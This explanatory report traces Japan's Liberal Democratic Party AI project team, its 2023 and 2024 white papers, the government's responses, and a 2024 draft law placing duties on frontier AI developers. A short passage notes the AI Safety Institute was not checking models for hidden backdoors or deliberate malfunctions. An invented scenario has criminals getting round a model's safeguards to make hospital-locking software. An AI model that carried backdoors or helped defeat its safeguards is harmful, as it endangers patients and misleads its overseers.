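# The LDP's AI project team, its AI White Papers and its draft Responsible AI law

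## The party team and how its proposals reach the government

The Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs is a policy committee of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955. The party set it up on 3 February 2023, just over two months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. Masaaki Taira chaired the team and Akihisa Shiozaki was its executive director; both sit in the lower house of the Diet, Japan's parliament. The team published a national AI strategy that April. A working group of outside lawyers and scholars helps the team with its writing. In February 2024, five volunteers from this group presented the outline of a law for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

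That outline never became a bill, and the AI law that the Diet passed in 2025 leaves out the outline's binding duties. The matter reopened in October 2026, when the government ordered a review of the law (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議*, 2026). Three of the five volunteers now belong to the Cabinet Office group that is drafting the changes.

### From a party paper to government policy

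A committee of the governing party cannot legislate or instruct a ministry, but it can call in officials and outsiders, question them, and recommend government action. The AI team belongs to the party's Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society. The title page of the Liberal Democratic Party's *デジタル・ニッポン 2024* (2024) lists that headquarters under the Policy Research Council. The council's approval turns a committee's paper into party policy. Committee members then take the paper to the prime minister, who is normally also the party's president, and the ministries decide whether to adopt its proposals.

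The first AI White Paper went through these steps in about three months. The team had a draft on 30 March 2023. Taira later announced that the council had approved it, and on 9 May the team handed it to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, according to nishio (2023), in *AI/web3PT proposes to Prime Minister Kishida to formulate a national strategy*, a machine-translated copy of the party's notice. That day Kishida announced a new AI council of experts and officials, Jiji Press reported in *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023). It met two days later. Kishida's office could hardly have planned the new council and found its members in two days, so the handover probably formally concluded discussions already under way, though we can't tell from the dates alone who persuaded whom.

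The party now repeats the exercise every spring. According to Washinmura (2026), a company that reported Taira's remarks on its website, Taira told investors and startups that the project teams publish in late April and May, the party fixes its policy around the end of May, and the government issues its own growth strategy two or three weeks later. He said a white paper's contents were highly likely to enter the party's growth strategy. Taira was promoting the party's own papers, and his claim fits proposals on spending and promotion better than those on regulation. In April 2024 the team recommended a minimal legal framework for the riskiest models, but the following year's law did not contain one.

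### Taira and Shiozaki

Taira came to AI policy from business and earlier work on digital assets. WebX's *Masaaki TAIRA*, a conference biography, describes Taira as a law graduate of Waseda University and a third-generation wholesaler at Tokyo's Ota fruit and vegetable market. According to TEAMZ, another conference organiser, Taira had already served twice as a deputy minister in the Cabinet Office, with duties that included IT policy the second time (2019–2020). In January 2022 Taira became chair of a party team on NFTs, which are tradable digital certificates of ownership. That team published a white paper about two months later, and the AI team copied the format and worked at the same pace.

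After the AI papers, Taira joined the cabinet of Shigeru Ishiba. In April 2025 the Cabinet Secretariat of Japan (2025) listed Taira as the minister responsible for digital reform of the administration and public finances, administrative reform and cybersecurity. Taira was the first minister to hold the cybersecurity brief and now heads the LDP's National Cybersecurity Strategy Headquarters, according to *【平将明･自民サイバー本部長に聞く（下）】何かあれば､政府は米フロンティアAI企業と緊密連携できるようになっている*, a November 2026 interview by 蔵前 and 伊藤 (2026). Under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, Taira also took over the party's subcommittee on AI and web3 (blockchain-based services that developed around digital assets), according to bitbank's *平将明議員、高市内閣下で引き続きAI・Web3の担当者に*.

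Shiozaki was admitted to the bar in 2002, became secretary to the chief cabinet secretary for a year in 2006, and was elected to the Diet in 2021, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's official profiles, *委員等プロフィール*. As a lawyer, Shiozaki specialised in corporate crises such as regulatory investigations and product recalls, according to WebX's *Akihisa Shiozaki*. The same page lists Shiozaki's post in the AI team as "Secretary General", another translation of the same Japanese title. The McCain Institute's *Akihisa Shiozaki* names Shiozaki as lead author of the 2023 white paper, but the paper itself lists only the team as its author, with Taira as chair.

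Shiozaki became parliamentary vice-minister of health in September 2023. The ministry's profile lists the AI post among past positions, so Shiozaki had probably left it before the volunteers presented their draft law in February 2024. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *List of Ministers, State Ministers and Parliamentary Vice-Ministers* shows Shiozaki as a State Minister, the rank just below cabinet minister, by November 2026. The list also includes the minister for AI strategy, Toshiharu Furukawa, but it doesn't give each State Minister's portfolio, so it doesn't show whether Shiozaki handles AI in that role.

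### The hearings

The team held seven hearings between 3 February and 23 March 2023, before it wrote anything. An annex to the 30 March draft of the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023) lists the speakers. The Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency spoke first, on the state of AI policy. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, spoke at the second session. Later speakers included Sony's research director Hiroaki Kitano, the head of the AI company Preferred Networks, Microsoft's Japanese arm and the chief operating officer of Stability AI, which makes image generators.

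The Liberal Democratic Party's second AI White Paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), lists 33 sessions held by the team from 10 April 2023 to 21 March 2024. The English edition adds a 34th, on 10 April 2024. By the team's count, over 80 experts took part. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was the guest at the first session. Jensen Huang, whose company NVIDIA designs most of the chips used to train AI models, came in December 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer and one of the field's best-known voices on AI risk, spoke in March 2024.

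Few parliamentary committees had that sort of access in 2023. The team also moved quickly, starting work when the government had no plans for a new AI strategy to follow the one of 2022. Its hearings regularly showed the party what the ministries were working on. National ministries and agencies presented at 14 of the 33 sessions, including the communications ministry at eight. The presentations often covered guidelines or international talks still in progress, so members could press officials on a text before it was final.

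The famous guests had less influence on the drafting than you might expect from their fame. Altman came eleven days after the date on the 2023 draft. Bengio spoke on government policy for advanced AI three weeks after the volunteers had presented their draft law, too late to shape it but in time for the white paper of 11 April 2024. In that paper, the team noted experts' warnings that humans might lose control of a future general AI. OpenAI returned eight days before the draft law, but the listed topic was its latest products.

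A more serious weakness is that neither guest list contains a trade union, a consumer organisation, a human rights group or an association of writers or artists. Yet the 2023 paper opens with Matsuo's prediction that AI would probably affect nearly all white-collar work, and both papers deal with copyright. For the second paper the team heard the Agency for Cultural Affairs on rights in training data, but this gave it only a ministry's view of creators' interests. Companies or industry associations presented at 23 of the 33 sessions, and researchers from universities and public institutes at eight. OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business each came twice in that year.

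The tilt was even stronger on regulation. The team held two sessions under the same title, on how to regulate in the new era of AI, in February and May 2023. The only outside speaker at the first was an association for AI contract-review technology, and the only one at the second was BSA, which represents large software companies. The team also heard from Robust Intelligence, a company that sells security testing for AI models, on AI risk in March 2023 and on third-party certification that July. The company's co-founder came back in 2024 for an industry association on AI governance. The first law professor on either list, Naoto Ikegai of Hitotsubashi University, appeared on 31 January 2024, sixteen days before he presented the draft law, which he had helped write.

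None of this proves that companies wrote the proposals. The lists give only the presenters and topics, and don't cover private meetings or show whom the members believed. A team captured by industry would also have been unlikely to produce a draft with fines and criminal penalties. The more likely problem is that the team heard a lot about what AI could do and what rules would cost, but little from people who would have to live with the results.

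### The working group

In the 2023 paper, the team thanked its working group for helping greatly to sort out the issues and write the text. One member's law firm went further, stating in a notice (Sanbe, 2023, *AI White Paper*) that the published text included the working group's own recommendations. The membership changed between the first paper and the draft law. English translations of the papers are unreliable on names (Ikegai appears as "Ikkai"), so the table follows the Japanese lists.

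| Name | Profession | 2023 white paper | 2024 draft law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keiji Tonomura (殿村桂司) | Lawyer, Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu | Yes | Yes |
| Okada (岡田淳) | Lawyer, Mori Hamada & Matsumoto | Yes | Yes |
| Masaharu Koyano (小谷野雅晴) | Lawyer, secretary to the working group in 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Hiroyuki Sanbe (三部裕幸) | Lawyer, Atsumi & Sakai | Yes | No |
| Takuya Kudo (工藤卓哉) | McKinsey & Company | Yes | No |
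| Naoto Ikegai (生貝直人) | Law professor, Hitotsubashi University | No | Yes |
| Hayato Maruta (丸田颯人) | Lawyer | No | Yes |

Okada's given name is written with a character that can be read as Atsushi or Jun. Everyone who wrote the draft law was a practising lawyer or a law professor. This suited them to turning policy into duties and penalties. But the draft would also have to define which models were large enough for the law to cover, and the group had no engineer who had trained a large model.

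Matsuo chaired Kishida's new AI Strategy Council, and Okada and Kitano were members, according to the minutes of its first meeting, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2023). So three of the council's eight experts had advised the party team or helped write its paper in the previous three months. This overlap is one reason the party's ideas reached the government so quickly. It also makes agreement between the party and the government's advisers weaker evidence than it looks.

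### Soft law and the position Japan started from

A recurring argument in the team's work concerns two ways of governing AI, soft law and hard law. Soft law means guidelines, principles and codes of conduct that carry no legal penalty. A ministry can revise them in months, and a company that ignores them risks its reputation and perhaps its contracts. Hard law means statutory duties that the state can enforce with orders, fines or prosecution. It takes longer to write and correct, but it can compel companies that are unwilling to cooperate.

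Japan had chosen soft law well before ChatGPT. Its AI strategies since the mid-2010s, led by the economy ministry, had aimed to promote innovation (Ichikawa, 2025). In 2019 a government council adopted principles for a "human-centred" AI society. From then on, according to the Liberal Democratic Party's 2023 paper, officials relied on guidelines and considered no binding rules for AI in general. Laws on fields such as medicine and transport applied to AI that fell within their scope. Meanwhile, the European Union had begun work on a law that sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk and regulates each accordingly. By March 2023 Taira's team thought the risks of keeping a framework entirely different from the West's would one day outweigh the benefits.

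Japan held the presidency of the G7, the group of seven large democracies, in 2023. At their summit in Hiroshima in May, the leaders told their ministers to set up talks on generative AI, called the Hiroshima AI Process, before the end of the year (Keguan Japan, 2023). In the same communiqué, they accepted that their countries might use different policy instruments to achieve trustworthy AI. The talks produced international guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI systems, and in December the G7 agreed on a framework that included both. The principles and code are voluntary, but each government may write them into its own law.

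Japan chose guidelines for business because, according to the Liberal Democratic Party's 2024 paper, they could adapt quickly to new technology and to very different kinds of risk. Officials of the communications and economy ministries presented the draft guidelines to the project team on 26 January 2024. Three weeks later, in the same series of meetings, the five volunteers argued for binding law.

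## What the 2023 white paper asked for and what the government did

Taira's team began to question Japan's reliance on guidelines in the AI White Paper of April 2023, ten months before the volunteers presented their draft law. The last of the paper's five parts covers regulation. The others cover a new national strategy with a central body for AI policy, the development of AI in Japan, its use in government and its use in business. The Liberal Democratic Party's 30 March draft of the paper contains thirty recommendations, most of them about promoting AI.

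### A strategy for catching up

The team argued that Japan was falling behind in AI and that the government had no plan to keep up with developments. In 2022 Japanese researchers made up 1.5% of the authors at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, against 45% from China and 21% from the United States. About 21% of Japanese companies had adopted AI, compared with 44% of American ones. The United States was planning to spend $2.6 billion on computing and data for AI, and Britain £900 million on supercomputers and related projects. The Japanese government intended to cover AI in one chapter of its annual innovation strategy. The team wanted a full national strategy "urgently" and a "control tower", the usual Japanese term for a body that coordinates the ministries.

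The experts the team consulted agreed that Japan couldn't easily build a competitive foundation model (a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks) in the short term with its own resources alone. The team therefore advised companies to build on foreign models straight away, so that they would learn the technology by using it and perhaps export the resulting products. It also asked the state to keep funding basic research in Japan, because the models would matter more over time and young engineers needed somewhere to train. Shiozaki told a Tokyo conference that summer that Japan would no longer build the "Battleship Yamato", according to a CNET Japan report that nishio copied in *We won’t build the Battleship Yamato anymore*. The Yamato was a giant Japanese warship of the Second World War, so Shiozaki was presumably ruling out a single huge prestige project. The white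 paper doesn't say how to divide the money between using foreign models and doing basic research at home, so a ministry could have claimed to follow it with almost any budget.

A lack of computing power was the main obstacle to home-grown models. The team cited research in which performance improved sharply once training used somewhere between 10²² and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Few organisations could afford that much computing, a single training run could last months, and developers usually needed several attempts. The team therefore proposed expanding the country's computing resources, following the example of the AI Bridging Cloud run by a national research institute, and sharing them between public and private users. It also complained that foreign image generators produced poor images of Japan because they had been trained on too few Japanese examples. It asked the government to lead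 the creation of Japanese text collections and to prepare public records for use in training.

The team wanted ministries to run pilot projects that would show results quickly, such as drafting answers to Diet questions, taking minutes and checking application forms. It also proposed guidelines on official use and a specialist team to help ministries adopt AI. The recommendations for business were softer. They included a survey of AI's effects on each industry, a chief digital officer in larger organisations, help with retraining and, "if necessary", guidelines on how companies should govern their use of AI.

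### The case for new rules

In the chapter on regulation, the team sorted the risks that foreign lawmakers were considering into three groups:

- Violations of human rights and harm to health or safety, including criminal use, the exploitation of children or disabled people, and mass surveillance.
- Threats to national security, including military use, cyberattacks, leaks of technology abroad and imported AI products that spy on their users.
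- Interference in democratic processes, including foreign meddling in elections, deepfakes of politicians and floods of AI-written comments on bills.

The team recommended that the government study foreign regulation and work out concrete measures, "including legal regulation", where these risks required them.

The white paper argued for moving closer to Europe and the United States. It said a separate framework would eventually do Japan more harm than good, because AI products would increasingly cross borders, the leading foundation models came mainly from Western companies, and security risks were growing. It also warned that Japan's AI market could become isolated.

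The first two reasons are weaker than they look, because a company that already meets European rules can often sell the same product in Japan, whether or not Japan has a similar law. The security argument is better, since a European law does little to protect a Japanese election. The team also assumed that Europe and the United States were moving towards compatible laws, but by early 2026 there was no longer one Western framework for Japan to join. In a chart from that time, the Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応* puts the United States under "non-regulation", the European Union under hard law, and Japan between them under voluntary measures.

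Still, the chapter was a departure for the governing party. The government had avoided binding rules for AI since 2019, and the team now treated their absence as a problem that would grow. But the team didn't propose a statute, and the chapter names no regulator, penalty or deadline. Because it sorts its concerns into three groups by type of harm, it doesn't say whether the developer, the seller or the user of a model should be responsible. Disinformation appears in two of the groups, security and democracy.

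In much of the chapter, the team asked for lighter regulation. It wanted to remove "analogue" rules faster, such as requirements for paper documents or visual inspections, and to make it easier for companies to test new services under special exemptions. It also warned that binding law alone couldn't keep up with AI, and suggested guidelines for copyright and for pupils' use of chatbots. This mixture probably helped the paper win approval within the party, since a ministry could act on the guidelines without agreeing to any new law.

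### What followed

The party returned to AI safety on 14 December 2023 with an urgent recommendation that called for an AI safety institute, among other things. The table lists that request alongside seven from the white paper.

| Recommendation | What the government did | When | Link to the party's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New national AI strategy | Covered generative AI in its annual innovation strategy, then adopted a separate AI Basic Plan | 2023; December 2025 | Weak: the plan came over two and a half years later, under the 2025 AI law |
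| Central body for AI policy | Set up the AI Strategy Team and the AI Strategy Council | By 11 May 2023 | Plausible: Kishida announced the council on the day of the handover |
| More computing power for foundation models | Expanded the AI Bridging Cloud and supported companies | From 2023 | Weak: the first money came from an earlier budget |
| Guidelines for AI in government | Agreed a common policy for the ministries and opened a secure test environment | By December 2023 | Possible: the action fits, but ministries had their own reasons to act |
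| Guidance on pupils' use of AI | Issued a provisional guideline for schools | By December 2023 | Weak: the ministry was already consulting experts |
| AI governance guidelines for business, if necessary | Published a draft for developers, providers and users | December 2023 | Weak: Kishida tied it to the Hiroshima AI Process |
| Study of legal measures for three kinds of risk | Relied first on companies' own controls and existing law | May 2023 | Some shared wording, but little action at first |
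| AI safety institute (December 2023) | Set up Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) | February 2024 | Close in time and content, but probably already planned |

The new strategy stalled. In May 2023 the council's experts chose to keep "the base of strategies and principles of the past", according to their *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*. The draft innovation strategy that followed included support for generative AI and measures against copyright infringement and data leaks, according to Digital Watch's *Japan’s draft Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023*. The draft was close to what the ministries had planned before the white paper appeared. Japan's first AI Basic Plan did not come until December 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years*. In the plan's English text, the Cabinet Office (2026) still described slow adoption as a major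 bottleneck for AI development in Japan, much as the team had in 2023.

The government set up the central body much faster, but it was more thinly staffed than the phrase "control tower" suggests. The AI Strategy Team brought together officials from the relevant ministries under Hideki Murai, an adviser to Kishida. In its urgent recommendation, the LDP pointed out that these officials were doing the work alongside their ministry jobs, and asked for full-time staff.

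The white paper can't have prompted the budget used to expand the AI Bridging Cloud. At the council's first meeting, the economy minister promised to pay for the expansion from the previous year's supplementary budget, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan. That fiscal year ended on 31 March 2023, one day after the date on the team's draft. Builders of language models could later reserve 40 to 80 of the cloud's computing nodes for up to 60 days, according to the science ministry. In November 2023, a new supplementary budget provided a much larger sum for AI, about 300 billion yen. The party may have had more influence on that budget, though by then the economy and science ministries both had programmes to expand.

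In other respects the government went further than the team. One member of the council wanted Japan to build a model at least as large as GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The member argued that people who had only observed a model from outside, as a black box, might write safety rules that held back the technology. The communications ministry planned to begin giving domestic developers Japanese training data around the start of 2024.

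### Were most of the recommendations realised?

In April 2024 the team judged that most of its 2023 proposals had been "realised" or were "being carried out", according to the Liberal Democratic Party's overview of its second white paper. The overview also called the first white paper the "Big Bang" of Japanese AI.

The claim about results is fair, but many of the recommendations were easy to meet. Of the seven white paper recommendations in the table, five were complete or under way by then: the central body, computing, government use, schools, and business guidelines. About half of the paper's thirty recommendations are for the government to "support", "encourage" or "strengthen" something, which a ministry can nearly always show it is doing. The two in the table that lagged were also the most ambitious. The government hadn't written the new national strategy, which came first in the paper,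 and had made little progress on law for the three kinds of risk. In its May 2023 summary, the AI Strategic Council wanted companies to assess their own risks first and the government to use existing laws and guidelines where it could, with new measures only where these might fail.

The "Big Bang" is harder to defend because it is a claim about cause. The party had already written in December 2023 that government work on AI sped up after the white paper "and other" prompts, and it listed the Hiroshima AI Process and the AI Strategy Council among the results. But ChatGPT had made AI a public issue in Japan before the team wrote anything. Japan also held the G7 presidency, which Kishida cited at the council's first meeting as a reason to lead on international rules. The G7's digital ministers had agreed at the end of April to set up talks on generative AI. The education minister told the same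 council meeting that officials were already consulting experts on material for schools.

To show that the party made a difference, you would need evidence that these other pressures don't explain. Matching text can help if the wording is unusual and has no other obvious source. An official document crediting the party would be stronger evidence, as would testimony from officials that they changed a plan because of the paper.

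Similar wording in the white paper and the council's records does not necessarily show the party's influence. At the council's first meeting, one member compared generative AI to the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet. The white paper contains almost the same comparison, but only in a quotation from Kitano, the Sony research director, who also sat on the council. Two weeks later, the council's experts mentioned the engine in the first lines of their summary. Kitano could have brought the comparison to the council without the party's help.

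The match is closer on regulation, where another member defended "reasonable regulation" that took account of serious human rights violations, national security and interference in democracy. These are the white paper's three areas, in the same order. The minutes don't name the speaker, but it was probably Okada, the only practising lawyer on the council and a member of the party's working group. The party's framework therefore reached the government's advisers, but they didn't keep it in the council's summary, which lists seven risks, from data leaks to unemployment, and leaves matters of security to "specialized divisions".

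### The urgent recommendation and the AI Safety Institute

The party's December recommendation is a page and a half long. In it, the party responded to events abroad, citing the AI safety summit in Britain, the new British and American safety institutes, an American executive order and security guidelines from agencies in 18 countries. It asked the Japanese government to set up its own institute "urgently", with experts in national security, cybersecurity and AI. The institute would work on standards, research AI safety, train specialists and cooperate with its British and American counterparts.

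Kishida announced AISI one week later. According to the Cabinet Office of Japan's minutes of the council's seventh meeting, the institute would study ways to evaluate AI safety, help write standards and work with similar bodies abroad. These tasks closely match the party's request, but a ministry could have drawn the same list from the British and American examples, which were the ones Kishida mentioned. The Yomiuri newspaper had reported the plan on 16 December, two days after the party's recommendation, according to tt-ai's list of links in *AI Safety Institute*. Officials had almost certainly started work before the party published its request. The party may have known of their plans and backed them, which could still have affected the budget or the date.

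The evidence of the party's influence is clearer in a later case. In December 2025 the party's subcommittee on AI and web3 called for a stronger AISI, and in early 2026 Cabinet Office officials wrote a paper titled as a response to that and other proposals. They printed the party's requests beside Prime Minister Takaichi's instructions and turned several of the requests into tasks, such as more flexible pay and staff on loan from other ministries. But when they traced AISI's founding to Kishida's instruction of December 2023, they did not mention the party.

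Their paper also shows that the quick start had achieved little. AISI had 31 staff, some of whom also worked elsewhere, while its British counterpart had more than 200. It couldn't evaluate models with its own tools, and it wasn't checking them for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. The party had asked for security experts at the institute in 2023, but two years later AISI still lacked much of the capacity for that work.

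The government took up only part of the party's other main request of December 2023, which was to work towards legislation to secure compliance (*rikō kakuho*) with the planned business guidelines. A week later, Kishida used the same phrase when he promised to consider how to secure compliance in light of international trends, but he left out the word "legislation".

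## How the 2024 draft law would regulate frontier developers

The five volunteers presented a nineteen-slide outline of a "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI (tentative name)" on 16 February 2024. The slides carry the name of the Liberal Democratic Party's project team but credit the work to the five by name. The draft law was neither a bill nor party policy. It had no numbered articles, and the volunteers listed many of the hardest decisions as points for discussion.

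A day earlier, the Nikkei newspaper had reported that the party would propose a law on generative AI within 2024, with penalties for developers such as OpenAI (Sugiyama and Komiya, *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*, Reuters). The volunteers, however, gave no date and left the question of when the law would take effect for later study.

### Two scenarios for a country without a law

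The volunteers argued that Europe, the United States and China were moving towards binding rules for frontier models while Japan still relied on guidelines. They described two ways this could hurt Japan.

In scenario A, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process and similar frameworks offers a service in Japan using its own frontier model. The Japanese government can't assess the risk because it knows nothing about the model's specifications, training data or security. In scenario B, a large Western developer normally gives Japan some information voluntarily. When something goes wrong, the company deals first with American and European regulators, because they have legal powers over it. The Japanese government then gets less information and gets it later, while the damage spreads.

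Scenario B is the more persuasive argument for a Japanese statute. A company in a crisis has a limited number of engineers and lawyers, so it will probably respond to an authority that can punish it before one that can only make requests. Scenario A describes a real gap in the government's knowledge, but a statute may not close it, because a foreign company with no staff or assets in Japan could ignore a Japanese regulator.

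The volunteers somewhat overstated how far the United States had moved toward binding regulation. They acknowledged that President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 bound only federal agencies, but pointed to existing defence production law and to a rule the Commerce Department had proposed in January 2024, which would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. In a 2024 comparison, Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) described American policy as mainly soft law, with hard law for particular purposes such as national security. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than a year after the volunteers' presentation.

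### Which developers the law would cover

The state would first designate developers of foundation models "of a certain scale and purpose". Only these developers would have the new duties. Existing laws and guidelines would still apply to everyone who builds, sells or uses AI.

The volunteers suggested measuring scale and purpose by the number of parameters, the training data, and whether the model was for general use, but didn't decide which to use. Each measure would cover different companies. A parameter threshold might include a start-up that adapts someone else's very large open model but miss the developer of a smaller, more capable one. Training data better reflects the original developer's work, but outsiders can rarely check it. The suggestions leave out the computing power used in training, which both the American order and the European Union's AI Act used to identify the largest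 models.

The volunteers also left open how the state would identify these developers. It could require them to report themselves, but it would then probably need a penalty for those that failed to. Or it could designate them itself, but officials might then need powers to investigate, since developers often keep a model's size secret.

The law's territorial reach was also undecided. One option was to cover only models used in services offered in Japan, wherever the developer had trained them. That would include the main American developers but exclude any model that a company used only inside its own laboratories.

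The draft law was not aimed at small companies, according to Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024), a law firm's newsletter. But the slides do not explicitly exempt them, so whether the law covered them would depend on where the state set the threshold.

### The seven duties

The volunteers took the duties from eight voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September.

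| US voluntary commitment | Duty in the 2024 draft law | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Test models inside and outside the company for misuse, societal and national security risks | Test AI in especially high-risk areas, both in-house and externally | No list of risks such as biological or cyber misuse |
| Work towards sharing information on risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | Share risk information between companies and government | Shorter and more general |
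| Invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders to keep model weights safe | Invest in cybersecurity to protect unpublished weights | No mention of insiders |
| Encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities | Detection and reporting of vulnerabilities by third parties | Unclear whether developers must arrange this or only encourage it |
| Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example through watermarks | Tell users when generative AI is in use | Covers text too, but doesn't require a mark in the file |
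| Publish capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Publish capabilities and limitations | No mention of suitable uses |
| Prioritise research on societal risks | Promote research on societal risks | Little change |
| Develop frontier AI to address society's greatest challenges | None | Dropped |

Weights, in the third row, are a model's parameters, and anyone who steals them can run a copy.

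The volunteers didn't explain why they dropped the eighth commitment, but a regulator would have trouble deciding whether a company had done enough to address society's greatest challenges. In a separate part of the draft, they gave a similar task to the government, which would promote the use of AI on social problems, subsidise research, train and recruit specialists, and strengthen AISI.

The main developers had already promised to do what was on the American list, so they could hardly call the requirements the draft borrowed from it unreasonable in principle. But those promises used phrases such as "work toward" and "prioritize", and a court would need more exact wording before it could punish anyone.

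The duties also concern a developer's internal arrangements (*taisei seibi*) rather than the safety of its model. For example, a company that had no outside testing would break the law, but one that released a model with a dangerous flaw the testers had missed might not.

### Industry standards and state supervision

The law would state the duties only in general terms. Each developer or its industry association would write and publish detailed standards or a code of conduct, covering matters such as how often to test a model and how strong its security should be. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute attributed the choice of this approach, known as co-regulation, to the speed of technical change.

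The volunteers considered three ways to organise this work. Private standards bodies could write the rules, as they do for many European product laws. The government could convene companies and other interested groups to agree on a code. The third option was for private organisations to certify developers. None of these options specifies what happens if an industry sets itself a standard that is too easy to meet, and the slides list no power for the state to reject one.

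Designated developers would report regularly to the state, or to a third party such as AISI, on their compliance. The volunteers didn't decide whether developers should also publish these reports. Officials would review the reports and could hear from outside groups. They would then publish the results and, in some cases, ask for corrections. If a developer failed to comply or an incident occurred, the state could demand further information and inspect the developer's premises.

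Developers could face administrative surcharges or criminal penalties, but the volunteers did not specify the amounts or when prosecution would be justified. They were also inconsistent about what would count as an offence. One slide limits penalties to breaking the reporting duty or disobeying an order, while the summary slide covers breaches of "duties" in general. The slides also don't specify when officials could issue an order, as the supervision step mentions only requests for correction. An actual bill would have had to settle this, because ignoring a request might not be illegal.

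The volunteers took this cycle of designation, reporting and public review from Japan's 2020 law on the transparency of digital platforms. Under that law, the economy ministry designates the largest online shopping malls, app stores and advertising platforms, including those of Amazon, Rakuten, Apple and Google. The companies must disclose their terms to the businesses that trade through them, set up fair procedures and report every year. The ministry consults those businesses and outside experts before it publishes its assessment. A company that disobeys an order faces a fine of at most one million yen (less than $7,000 in early 2024), so the system depends mainly on publicity.

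This may work less well for AI developers. Merchants on a shopping site know when it changes its fees without warning and can complain to the ministry, but hardly anyone outside an AI company can tell whether it protects its model weights properly or has left out an important test. The state would need its own experts to judge the reports, and in February 2024 AISI was only beginning to hire them.

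### An invented incident

Suppose an American company called Halden offers a general-purpose model, well above any likely threshold, to hospitals, banks and the public in Japan. Halden notifies the government, or officials designate Halden themselves after learning the model's size. Halden then makes the seven required arrangements, follows a code written by its industry association, and reports to AISI. The state publishes a favourable review.

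A few months later, criminals get around the model's safeguards and use the model to write software that locks the records of several Japanese hospitals. Halden calls the American authorities first, as in scenario B. The draft law wouldn't clearly require it to call the Japanese authorities as well. The duty to share risk information might apply, but the slides set no deadline for reporting an incident, so how soon Halden called would depend on the industry code.

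The government could now demand a report and send inspectors to Halden's Tokyo office. The inspectors might find mostly sales staff there, with the engineers and technical records in California. If they still established that outside testers had tried to break the safeguards in English but never in Japanese, the state would publish this finding and ask Halden to extend its testing.

If Halden agrees, the case might well end without a penalty, since the attack is not in itself a breach of the seven duties. If it refuses, the state could impose a surcharge or prosecute, provided the final law made refusal an offence. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, a 3% surcharge would be $300 million, while a fine on the scale of the platform law's would be negligible. A private certifier, if the final scheme included one, could also suspend Halden's certificate. But the slides give the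 state no power to take the model offline, and the hospitals would have to seek compensation under other laws.

A ten-person company in Osaka that trains a small model to read invoices would avoid nearly all of these duties. The state wouldn't designate it, so it wouldn't have to file reports or pay for outside testing. Privacy law and the voluntary business guidelines would still apply. The same would be true if it built its invoice service on Halden's model, because the new duties would stay with Halden. A start-up that retrains a very large open model for its own purposes is a harder case, because the volunteers didn't settle who counts as the model's developer.

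### How the European law differs

The EU's AI Act, on which lawmakers had reached a political agreement in December 2023, covers much more than frontier models. It bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for high-risk ones, such as systems that screen job applicants. It also has rules for developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk". Only this last part has a counterpart in the volunteers' draft. The draft does not ban particular models or services because of their content, as Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute pointed out.

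The Japanese draft borrowed Europe's method of general duties and detailed standards, but it lacked two practical European provisions that would have helped in the Halden case. One requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. The other generally requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, whom officials can contact and hold to account.

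The volunteers put the highest European fine at 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, which is the AI Act's limit for banned practices such as certain kinds of social scoring. Article 101 limits fines for developers of general-purpose models to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The volunteers noted that the amount depended on the type of violation, but their table comparing rules for frontier developers gave only the higher limit, which made the European penalty look more than twice as severe as it was.

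### Objections from the software industry

BSA, a software association that the project team had heard from in 2023, commented on the draft on 11 April 2024. It supported the draft's aims and welcomed the role it gave to industry, but objected to much of the mechanism (BSA, 2024).

BSA's broadest complaint was about imposing duties on "frontier models" while the technology was still changing. It preferred rules for risky uses of AI, such as decisions on loans, jobs or medical treatment. It also thought that rules for developers alone might not be enough, because the company that uses a system knows more about its effects on customers. This is a good argument about unfair loan decisions, but it is weaker for a model that can help criminals attack hospitals, where the danger comes from what the model can do and the user does not intend to comply. The volunteers had also written their draft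 to supplement existing laws for providers and users, so it was never meant to cover every risk.

BSA's concern about rules becoming outdated quickly was better founded. Industry standards could keep the details of testing up to date, but not the legal definition of who must comply. Under the platform law, the government sets the size thresholds by cabinet order and can change them without going back to the Diet. The volunteers could have proposed the same for AI, though even a flexible threshold must be based on a sensible measure.

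BSA feared that the reporting rules would give officials more documents than they could handle and force companies to reveal trade secrets. It wanted officials to explain why they needed each piece of information and to keep it confidential, and it wanted developers to be able to withhold trade secrets. The first two requests would place little burden on the state. The third would damage the scheme, because a company could refuse to hand over the test results or security records that officials needed most.

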